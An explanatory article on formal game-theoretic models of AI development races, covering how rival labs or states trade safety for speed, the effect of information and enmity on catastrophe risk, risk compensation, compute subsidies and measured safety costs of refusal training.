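# Formal and strategic models of AI development races

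## What goes into a model of an AI race?

An AI development race is a competition between companies or states to build a powerful AI technology before their rivals do. The technology is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all mental work. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study these races with race models, which describe mathematically how rivals choose between speed and safety. Researchers build these models mainly to find out when competitors who understand a risk will take it anyway, and what would lead them to slow down.

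Two of the competitors described the problem themselves in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, shared a panel at Davos on 20 January. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but "would require some coordination". Amodei thought that AGI could be one to two years away and wished that Hassabis's five to ten years were right. When the moderator suggested that he could simply slow down, he answered, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down was very hard to get. Competition between himself and Hassabis, he added, was something the two of them could work out. (Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* also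 credits Amodei with the words "I would prefer that", about a slower pace; the Forum's machine-made transcript gives them to Hassabis.)

In a separate interview, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. "I think so," he said, as quoted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would be no use without worldwide agreement on at least some minimum standards. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace by September. A race model is a way to work out, from stated assumptions, why labs go fast even if their leaders would rather go slower.

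### The parts of a model

A race model must specify who the players are, what they can choose, what the winner gets, what a disaster destroys, what the players know about one another, and in what order they move.

The players are companies in some models and states in others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs, while *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China. The same equations can often describe either. In *Racing to Ruin*, for example, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms and note that the players could also be nation states.

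Models differ more in what the players choose. In the simplest, each developer picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no care) and 1 (full care), which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In Gan's model, labs choose what share of their computing power goes into making models more capable. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms advance at the same fixed speed and decide only when to stop permanently. Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) dropped that restriction in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where each firm sets a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment.

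The prize may go entirely to whoever finishes first, or it may be a stream of profit that depends on who is ahead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* uses a stream, in which a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α > β > 0. A firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, but because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance in step than if they both stand still. They would therefore want to keep developing even if neither could get ahead, so rivalry is only part of their incentive.

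The possibility of disaster separates AI race models from older economic models of patent races. In a patent race, several firms spend money on research, one gets the patent, and the rest lose what they spent. A firm that dislikes those odds can stay out. In most AI race models, a disaster ruins every racer's payoff, whoever caused it, so staying out gives no protection. Tan's *The Suicide Region* notes that failure can therefore lose a racer more than its sunk investment.

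When a disaster would hurt every developer, each has a selfish reason for care, but a weaker one than the total harm would justify. Suppose that three labs would each lose a stake worth 100 in a disaster, and that one of them can speed up in a way that adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. Speeding up adds 1 to each lab's expected loss and 3 to the total, but the lab that decides bears only its own 1, so it will speed up for any private gain larger than that. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The lab's own expected loss still gives it a reason for care that a patent racer lacks.

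Not every model shares the loss in this way. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game from earlier work by Domingos and Han, in which unsafe development builds up the risk of a setback that can affect only the winning company. In models where the loss is shared, usually only the racers share it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster affects firms only by ending their profits. They note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to the public.

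### Best replies, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

A small example shows how the parts combine. Two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 6, and each either holds back or races. If both hold back, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 3. If only one races, it wins unless disaster strikes, which has a one in three chance, so its expected payoff is 4 and the other developer gets nothing. If both race, each again has an even chance of the prize, but the chance of disaster rises to two in three, which reduces each developer's expected payoff to 1. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

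| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best reply* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by its rival. A's best reply is to race whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others', so no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both to race, which gives each a payoff of 1, though each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call a game with this structure a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each round of the game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, taken on its own, creates the same incentive, because the unsafe choice has a higher payoff than the safe one whatever the rival does.

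If racing alone were instead as dangerous as racing together, with a two-in-three chance of disaster, the lone racer's payoff would fall from 4 to 2. Every other payoff would stay the same.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side now prefers to hold back if its rival does, but still prefers to race if its rival races. In this *trust game*, also called a stag hunt, both sides holding back is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both racing. The game changes when a lone racer's risk of disaster passes one half, because its expected payoff then falls below half of 6, which is the 3 it would get by holding back.

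The zeros mean that a developer gains nothing when a rival succeeds safely. This is the highest degree of enmity, the term race models use for how much a racer loses when a rival wins safely instead of itself. With less enmity, holding back could be the better choice even against a rival that races.

Fudenberg and Koh find the same switch in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms choose when to stop instead of choosing between two moves. When the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, a firm prefers to continue regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Which game describes real AI developers is disputed, and the Davos remarks do not settle it. Transformer called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma, while Fudenberg and Koh took the same remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But in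 both tables each side prefers a joint pause (3) to a joint race (1), so a chief executive in either game would support a pause that bound everyone. The games differ in what a company would do once it knew the others had stopped, and Hassabis was asked only what he would advocate.

The right policy depends on which table applies. In the first, each side gains 1 by breaking a joint pause, so the pause needs penalties. In the second, a side that breaks the pause loses 1, so each side needs only good reason to believe that the other will keep to it.

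Whether players in the trust game hold back depends on information and timing. If A moves first and B sees A hold back, B's best reply is to hold back as well, so A can count on a payoff of 3 and has no reason to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would respond to restraint by racing, and A, expecting this, races from the start. If B cannot see A's move in the trust game, it has to guess. If B thinks A will hold back with probability x, holding back earns B 3x on average, and racing earns it 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x. Holding back is better only when x is above one half, so two players who both want restraint can still end up racing if each doubts the other enough.

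Models differ in what the players can see. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which information about capabilities is unknown, private or public. (Capability, in this literature, means a racer's power to develop the technology, not counting any gain from cutting safety.) In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm may learn only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company's internal progress can stay hidden until it deploys the result.

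### The chance of winning and the chance of disaster

In the tables a developer wins for certain, has an even chance, or loses. Models with finer choices need a rule for everything in between, and economists call such a rule a *contest success function*: a formula that turns rivals' efforts or performance into each one's chance of winning. A common form for two racers with performance a and b gives the first a chance of

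a^m / (a^m + b^m).

Some models make each racer's chance of winning proportional to its performance raised to a power m. The exponent m measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A racer that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times in three if m is 1, and eight times in nine if m is 3. Fudenberg and Koh use a function of this family in their leading example and credit it to Gordon Tullock's work of 1980 and a later treatment by Stergios Skaperdas. Gan applies a version of it to arrival dates. With the sensitivity Gan fits, a lab that arrives one month before two equal rivals has about a 35 percent chance of taking the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

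A model that unfolds over time needs a *hazard rate* for disasters, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added from month to month. If λ is the hazard rate, the chance of getting through a period without a disaster is e^(−H), where H is the sum (strictly, the integral) of λ over the period. In Gan's example, the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, so H is 0.12 and the chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if no disaster has happened earlier.

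Models also differ in where they assume the danger comes from, and this assumption strongly affects what a pause can achieve. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so if the leading firm stops after its rival has stopped, the danger ends at once and the firm keeps its profits. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the most capable AI exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. A pause there leaves the danger in place until the threshold catches up. Gan includes both a hazard from using an AI of a given capability and a hazard from training a more capable one, and assumes that accumulated safety knowledge reduces both.

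### Where the models came from

The economic models in this family begin with patent races. Fudenberg and Koh trace them to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), which related market structure to the speed of research through a single investment choice. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) let firms observe one another, so their models could describe a firm that moves early to shut out a rival, a follower that leaps ahead, and a laggard (the racer behind in capability) that becomes discouraged. None of these models included a disaster shared by all the racers.

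A second line of work, the study of arms races, comes from international relations and goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for two states that arm in response to each other. A 2013 Oxford report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman combined the two lines in the first formal model of an AI race, in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on that model, lists some later work: Han and colleagues introduced evolutionary game theory in 2020, and Naudé and Dimitri described the race as a bidding contest but did not discuss safety.

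Economists began working seriously on AI races in 2026, when Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan all produced models. The newer models were written in direct response to events. *Racing to Ruin* opens with the Davos remarks, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, dated 24 September, opens with Amodei's call that month for pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up.

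### One decision, many decisions, or none

The models also differ in how much reasoning the players do. In a one-shot model, each developer chooses once, without seeing what the others have chosen, and the outcome then depends on those choices and on chance. The Oxford model and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are both one-shot. Such models are easy to solve and show clearly how a larger prize or an extra competitor changes behaviour, but they cannot represent a developer that pauses, waits to see whether its rival follows, and starts again if it does not.

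Models that unfold over time can represent this. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when states will deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. The race in *Humans Are More Diverse* has a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. For such games, modellers usually require a stricter equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing its plan after any possible course of events, including those that never occur. This rules out threats that a player would not carry out when the time came. Gan's model lies between the two kinds because each lab fixes its research share once, but capability, safety knowledge and danger then develop month by month through the takeoff period. That period runs from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every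 field.

A third approach does not assume that players calculate their best choice. Evolutionary models have a large population in which choices spread if they earn more than average and become rarer if they earn less, a rule known as the replicator dynamic. LaCroix and Mohseni set out this approach in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020). It can be applied to the two tables above by letting x be the share of the population that holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing always earns more, so restraint dies out if some of the population already races at the start. In the trust game, restraint earns 3x and racing earns 1 + x, as before. A population in which 60 percent hold back at the start therefore moves towards universal restraint, and one that starts at 40 percent moves towards universal racing.

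## Why do racers cut safety in the first formal model?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version in *AI & Society*, 2016) describes a race in which a team can overtake a more capable rival by taking less care. Gan still credits the model with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. The amount of safety racers give up in the model can be calculated exactly, and it depends heavily on what they know.

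### Teams, scores and payoffs

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety level s, from 0 to 1, and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster.

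A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* explains that if e is 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. If e is 1, the team regards the two as equally bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

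μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 5, a team that drops every precaution makes up a fifth of the capability gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If μ is 0.5, it makes up twice that gap, so the weakest team could beat the strongest by being careless. A higher μ therefore means less risk, whatever the teams know, and when μ is close to zero the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think policy can do little about μ, because the technology largely determines it, but they suggest directing research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

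Safety lowers a team's score, but it also makes winning worth more. A team that wins with s = 0 is certain to cause a disaster and gets nothing. *Superintelligence 28 collaboration*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes the general point that a racer will often accept a lower chance of winning for a more valuable prize. Each team in the model weighs its chance of winning against the value of the prize, and in equilibrium no team wants to trade any more of one for the other.

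### No team knows any capability

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams are then in the same position, and in the symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s. Each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. This wins it the race in those cases where its best rival would have beaten it by less than ε, and the probability of such a case works out at ε/μ for any number of teams. Winning in such a case is worth es, because the team gets s instead of (1 − e)s. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/μ. The cost comes from the races that the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n and are now more likely, by ε, to end in disaster. That cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives

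s = μ/(en), or 1 if μ/(en) is more than 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and otherwise zero.

With maximal enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, two teams both choose full safety, and there is no risk. Five teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.4, and the risk is 60 percent. Cutting safety makes a team's own victories more likely to end in disaster, but a team among five expects to win only one race in five, so this lowers its expected payoff by less. The gain from overtaking a rival stays the same.

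The five teams gain nothing from the risk they take. All have cut safety to 0.4, so each still wins one race in five, and its chance of both winning and succeeding is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent. If all five had kept full safety, it would be 20 percent. But a team that returned to full safety while the other four stayed at 0.4 would win only about 3 percent of races.

Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI research was close to a situation in which teams do not know their own capability, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues, writing about nation states ten years later, treat this case as a lower bound, because a real competitor probably has some idea of how to build the technology.

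### Each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, can adjust its safety to it, so its strategy is now a function s(x). Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which every team uses the same function and a more capable team always has a higher score. Otherwise, a team would do better to destroy some of its own capability. The most capable team therefore always wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1), the probability that all n − 1 rivals have capability below x.

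Again let the team lower its safety by ε, which raises its score by ε. Along the equilibrium function, one extra unit of capability raises a team's score by only 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability, because a more capable team also spends more on safety. A cut of ε therefore helps as much as ε/(1 − s′(x)) of extra capability would. It raises the chance of winning by

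ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / [(1 − s′(x)) μ^(n−1)],

and each race won in this way is worth es(x), as before. The cost is ε times the probability of winning anyway, (x/μ)^(n−1). Setting the two equal and cancelling the common factors leaves

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A straight line through zero, s(x) = kx, satisfies this equation if e(n − 1)k = 1 − k. So k is 1/(en − e + 1), and

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if x is at least en − e + 1.

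The number μ has dropped out. It affects how capable the teams are likely to be, but not how much care a team of given capability takes. With K written for en − e + 1, the capability at which a team first takes full care, the chance of disaster is

1 − nμ/[(n + 1)K] if μ is less than K, and K^n/[(n + 1)μ^n] otherwise.

For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, K is 2 and each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 33 percent, compared with zero when the teams had no information.

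The difference arises because the teams' scores are now closer together. When both teams chose the same safety level, their scores were spread over a range of 2, as their capabilities were. Now the stronger team spends half its advantage on safety, which narrows the range of scores to 1. A small cut in safety is therefore more likely to turn a loss into a win, which makes cutting more tempting. For five teams, the risk is 67 percent.

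### Every team knows every capability

If all capabilities are public, what matters is the lead, Δ, of the most capable team over the second. Suppose that the leader chooses safety s. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. If it wants to win, it has to make up a deficit of Δ, so its own safety must be just below s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff from winning. Undercutting the leader pays only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means that s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/e without provoking a challenge:

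s = Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is at least e.

If the leader sets its safety at exactly Δ/e, the second team is indifferent between staying behind and overtaking, since both give it (1 − e)Δ/e. For example, if two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the lead Δ is 0.3 and the leader sets its safety at 0.6. The second team gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it stays behind. To overtake, it must reduce its own safety to just under 0.3, which is worth no more. If the leader had chosen 0.8 instead, staying behind would have been worth 0.4 and overtaking almost 0.5, so the second team would have overtaken.

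The second team's choice of safety level stops the leader from taking more care than this. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the second team's equilibrium safety as (1 − e)Δ/e when the lead is smaller than e. In the example, that safety level is 0.3, so both teams have a score of 0.9 and the leader wins the tie. The leader would lose the race if it took any more care. At maximal enmity the formula gives zero, so the second team takes no precautions and still loses.

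To find the overall chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average the leader's risk over all possible leads. The result is

1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ is less than e,

and when μ is larger, the same expression plus (μ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)μ^n], which corrects for the races in which the leader is far enough ahead to be fully safe. With e = 1 and μ = 2, a leader of two teams has a lead smaller than 1, and so cuts safety, in 75 percent of races. The risk is 42 percent. With five teams the average lead shrinks from 0.67 to 0.33, the leader cuts safety in 97 percent of races, and the risk is 67 percent.

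### When knowledge makes the race more dangerous

The table gives the chance of disaster, worked out from the three formulas, for several kinds of race.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
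| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call this result, the model's best known, an information hazard, meaning a case in which people would be better off not knowing something true. In their abstract, they go further and say that danger increases the more teams know about one another and themselves. The fourth row is an exception, as they acknowledge in the body of the report, because public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

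The third and fourth rows show the source of the exception. At maximal enmity, the winner's average safety is 17 percent under both public and private information. When enmity falls by half, average safety under public information doubles to 33 percent, because the leader's safety is Δ/e. Under private information it rises only to 22 percent, because safety for two teams is x/(1 + e), and halving e lowers 1 + e by much less than half.

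Lowering enmity always reduces the risk, but cannot eliminate it when teams have private information. With two teams and μ at 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 67 percent even as enmity approaches zero, when the teams hardly care which of them wins. A team that decided on its own to be more careful would risk losing to a less capable team, which in this equilibrium takes even less care. The two teams could avoid this by agreeing to be safe. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity through trust-building, shared technology and joint projects, and note that the same coordination might let teams agree to leave the equilibrium.

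At high values of μ, private information is much safer than public information. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent if capabilities are private and 9.7 percent if they are public. When capabilities are private, the winner is dangerous only if every team has low capability, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^n. Public information makes the winner dangerous whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are highly capable, and the probability of such a close race shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ.

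Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more information where μ and enmity are both low, and guard it where either is high, although they add that secrecy can hinder trust. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, doubted the result about teams knowing their own capability. Each team in the model chooses a safety level and keeps it until the AI exists, but the leaders of a real laboratory might raise safety sharply if they learned that their current work was close to being dangerous. Knowing their own capability would then help. The objection seems fair, because teams in the model treat their own strength only as a competitive advantage and cannot respond to it as a sign of danger.

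### More teams, and one exception

With no information or with public information, an extra team never reduces the risk and usually increases it. With private information, the effect depends on μ. When e is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 78 to 86 percent if μ is 0.5, but lowers it from 3.0 to 1.3 percent if μ is 5.

A team with more rivals takes less care. Among two teams, any team with a capability of 1.5 or more is fully safe, while among five the threshold is 3. But the winner is the most capable team, so a race is dangerous only if *all* the teams fall below the threshold. The chance of this is 0.3², or 9 percent, for two teams and 0.6⁵, or 7.8 percent, for five. The best of five weak teams is also likely to be closer to the threshold than the best of two, so the average risk when every team is below it is one in three for two teams and one in six for five. Multiplying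 this average by the chance that all the teams fall below the threshold gives an overall risk of 3.0 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

The exception does not hold for larger numbers of teams. With the same e and μ, the risk is lowest at four teams, at 1.25 percent. It is 4.8 percent at eight teams, more than with two, and 17 percent at ten, because the threshold for full safety has risen above the highest capability any team can have. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to influence their number. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

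### What depends on the best score always winning

Emery-Xu and colleagues object in particular to the assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. They call it strong because research involves luck. Several of the results above rely on this assumption.

The exact rule s = Δ/e depends on the assumption that a lead of a given size protects the leader either completely or not at all. The same assumption makes the second team's recklessness harmless, since a team that always loses never gets to use its AI. If it sometimes won by luck, its low safety would add directly to the danger.

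The finding that public information is riskier than private information at high enmity also depends on this assumption. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a higher score only makes victory more likely, and private information becomes the riskier of the two once luck matters enough. Two other results hold in both versions. Having no information is at least as safe as having private information, and more enmity never makes a race safer.

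Their version has only two competitors, so it cannot show what happens to the exception for larger numbers of teams. That exception, too, relies on the most capable team always winning. In the example, five teams are safer than two because a weak and careless team can win only if all the others are weak. If luck also affected the race, a weak team could beat a strong one.

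## Does safety always cost speed?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, full safety lowers every team's score by one point. Real precautions can set a developer back more than that, or not at all. A company loses time if it holds back a finished AI for months of checks, but not if it picks the safer of two equally fast designs. Safety can even help a developer win if customers and operators insist on reliable systems. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) points out that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car that performs well but is unsafe.

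### Putting a price on safety

A small change to the model covers all three cases. Let a team's score be c − θs, where θ is the number of points that full safety takes off the score. Armstrong and colleagues in effect set θ at 1, so the results below are illustrative and do not come from their report.

Suppose that no team knows any capability. A cut in safety now raises a team's score by θ times as much as before, so the gain from cutting is multiplied by θ while the cost stays the same. The equilibrium becomes

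s = μ/(θen), or 1 if μ/(θen) is more than 1.

For five teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, halving θ from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the risk from 60 percent to 20 percent. If θ is 0.4 or less, every team takes full care. If θ is zero, a team gains nothing by cutting safety, and if θ is negative, the careful team also has the higher score, so the dilemma disappears.

Reducing how much safety slows teams down lowers risk less when teams know more about capabilities. Halving θ has the same effect on risk as doubling μ, so the earlier formulas still apply. For the same five teams, the risk falls from 67 to 33 percent if capabilities are private, but only to 45 percent if they are public, because the leader is often too close to its nearest rival to be fully safe and stay ahead.

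### How safer technology can bring more risk

In this illustration, making safety easier to achieve always reduces the danger. Research that makes powerful AI less dangerous may not always do so, because developers may respond by building more powerful AI. Taking more risk because a technology has become safer is called *risk compensation*. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe study it in an August 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, which follows a 2021 paper by four of them. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that after a safety breakthrough, an AI of given performance is safer than before, but a developer can also accept the added risk of a better-performing one, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

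In an invented example, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Each can use a cautious version of its AI, which has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, or a risky version, which has a 40 percent chance. If both use the same version, each has an even chance of winning. If only one uses the risky version, that developer wins 65 percent of the time.

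When both developers are cautious, each expects 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. A developer that switched to the risky version alone would expect 0.6 × 65 = 39, so neither switches. Then a breakthrough cuts the danger of the risky version to 10 percent. A developer that switches alone now expects 0.9 × 65 = 58.5, and one whose rival has switched expects 45 if it follows and about 35 if it stays cautious. Both therefore switch, which raises the total risk from 1 percent to 10 percent and also lowers each developer's expected payoff from 49.5 to 45.

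| Danger of the risky version | Payoff from switching alone | Version both use | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39.0 | Cautious | 1% |
| 25% | 48.8 | Cautious | 1% |
| 20% | 52.0 | Risky | 20% |
| 10% | 58.5 | Risky | 10% |
| 5% | 61.8 | Risky | 5% |
| 0.5% | 64.7 | Risky | 0.5% |

After the switch, further safety gains reduce the total risk one for one, because the developers have no riskier version left to choose. Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit a performance boundary, a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are careless and already at the boundary. Companies that are holding back can cancel out a small improvement by holding back less.

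A rise in total risk, as in the example, is a more extreme outcome. Modeling Cooperation considers it "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because in the working paper's model it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance, together with one particular contest success function. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that it can also happen to a single lab with no rivals. Let G be the benefit the lab gets from its AI if there is no disaster, k the value of doing without the AI, and R the amount of safety research. A disaster is worth 0, and the chance of avoiding one is e^(−G/R). The lab's expected payoff is then

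(G + k)e^(−G/R),

which is highest at G = R − k, provided that R is larger than k. The chance of avoiding disaster works out at e^(−(1 − k/R)), which falls as R rises. With k = 1, for instance, doubling the research from 2 to 4 leads the lab to triple G from 1 to 3, and its chance of avoiding disaster drops from 61 to 47 percent.

This result holds only if the lab can always gain more from a more ambitious AI. If G cannot exceed 3, raising R to 8 brings the chance of avoiding disaster back up to 69 percent, and raising it to 30 brings it to 90 percent. The post compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much less dangerous.

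A commenter on the post doubted that risk compensation mattered for AI yet, because labs were not holding back much for safety. The post's author largely agreed, but thought this could well change. Developers withheld some releases on safety grounds in 2026, which weakens the objection. According to the post, compensation will probably be only partial in most cases, partly because developers take time to respond to safety improvements. For states, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that compensation can weaken or reverse safety gains when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

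The effect of safety research depends on which AI it makes safer. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends work that makes a moderately capable AI safer without adding as much safety to a more powerful one that a lab is holding back out of fear. Lowering θ in the first illustration has this effect. A team's safety at a given score is (c − score)/θ, so a lower θ adds most safety at low scores, and the team loses more safety if it raises its score.

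### When cheaper compute buys safety

Jensen and colleagues study a different way to influence developers, through the price of computing power, or compute. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends an amount X on performance, it achieves a performance of p = BX^β, and its chance of winning is its share of all the developers' performance. If it spends Y on safety, its odds of avoiding a disaster are

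AY^α p^(−τ).

Odds of 9, for example, mean a 90% chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly the results improve with more compute. The exponent τ, which Jensen and colleagues write as θ, measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance rises. They call a high value a large *safety tax*, a term they take from the AI researcher Paul Christiano for the extra burden of deploying an AI aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one.

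When compute gets cheaper, a developer can buy more safety work and more performance. Doubling the compute spent on each multiplies the developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − τβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9, a 90 percent chance. If τ is 0.5, doubling the compute raises the chance to about 91 percent. If τ is 2, it lowers the chance to about 86 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition applies to a race between identical developers: cheaper compute makes the race safer if τ is below α/β and more dangerous if τ is above it. They solved the model by computer for many sets of values, so their findings are patterns in those results rather than proofs.

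A government or cloud provider could also subsidise just one developer. Unless τ is low, a small subsidy can increase the danger. A large enough subsidy brings the risk close to zero, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap compute for safety. This result assumes a prize of fixed size. If developers also wanted more powerful AI for its own sake, even a developer with no serious rival would have a reason to keep spending on performance. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes the related point that the safety budget of a single reasonable developer in a hurry grows with progress in capability.

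If a subsidy has to be modest, the best recipient depends on τ. In one example, a developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute, and the subsidy halves the price for whoever receives it. At moderately high values of τ, subsidising the stronger developer is best, because a longer lead reduces the pressure on it to cut safety. At very high values, subsidising nobody is best. When τ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker developer is safer than subsidising the stronger one, because a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut safety.

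Subsidising the more careful developer does not always make a race safer. It does if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival believes safety is far easier to achieve than the careful developer does. If their beliefs differ less, subsidising the rival can do more good. The same is often true when the careful developer is careful because it expects a disaster to harm it more. It will not sacrifice much safety to keep up with a subsidised rival, whereas a less careful developer would cut corners if it fell behind.

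### What safety has cost so far

Several groups have measured how much capability current AI models lose when they are made safer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took an open 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason step by step, and trained it further to refuse harmful requests. They used 1,000 examples from either SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning, or DirectRefusal, whose examples contain a short fixed thought and a refusal. They then tested the model on three sets of mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 harmful prompts.

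| | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics processors, but the loss of capability was large. DirectRefusal left the model less accurate than before it learned to reason, when it scored 40.8 percent. The gain in safety for a given loss of capability varied widely. SafeChain lowered a second model's accuracy on the science questions alone by one percentage point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. A third model lost eight points on those questions and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

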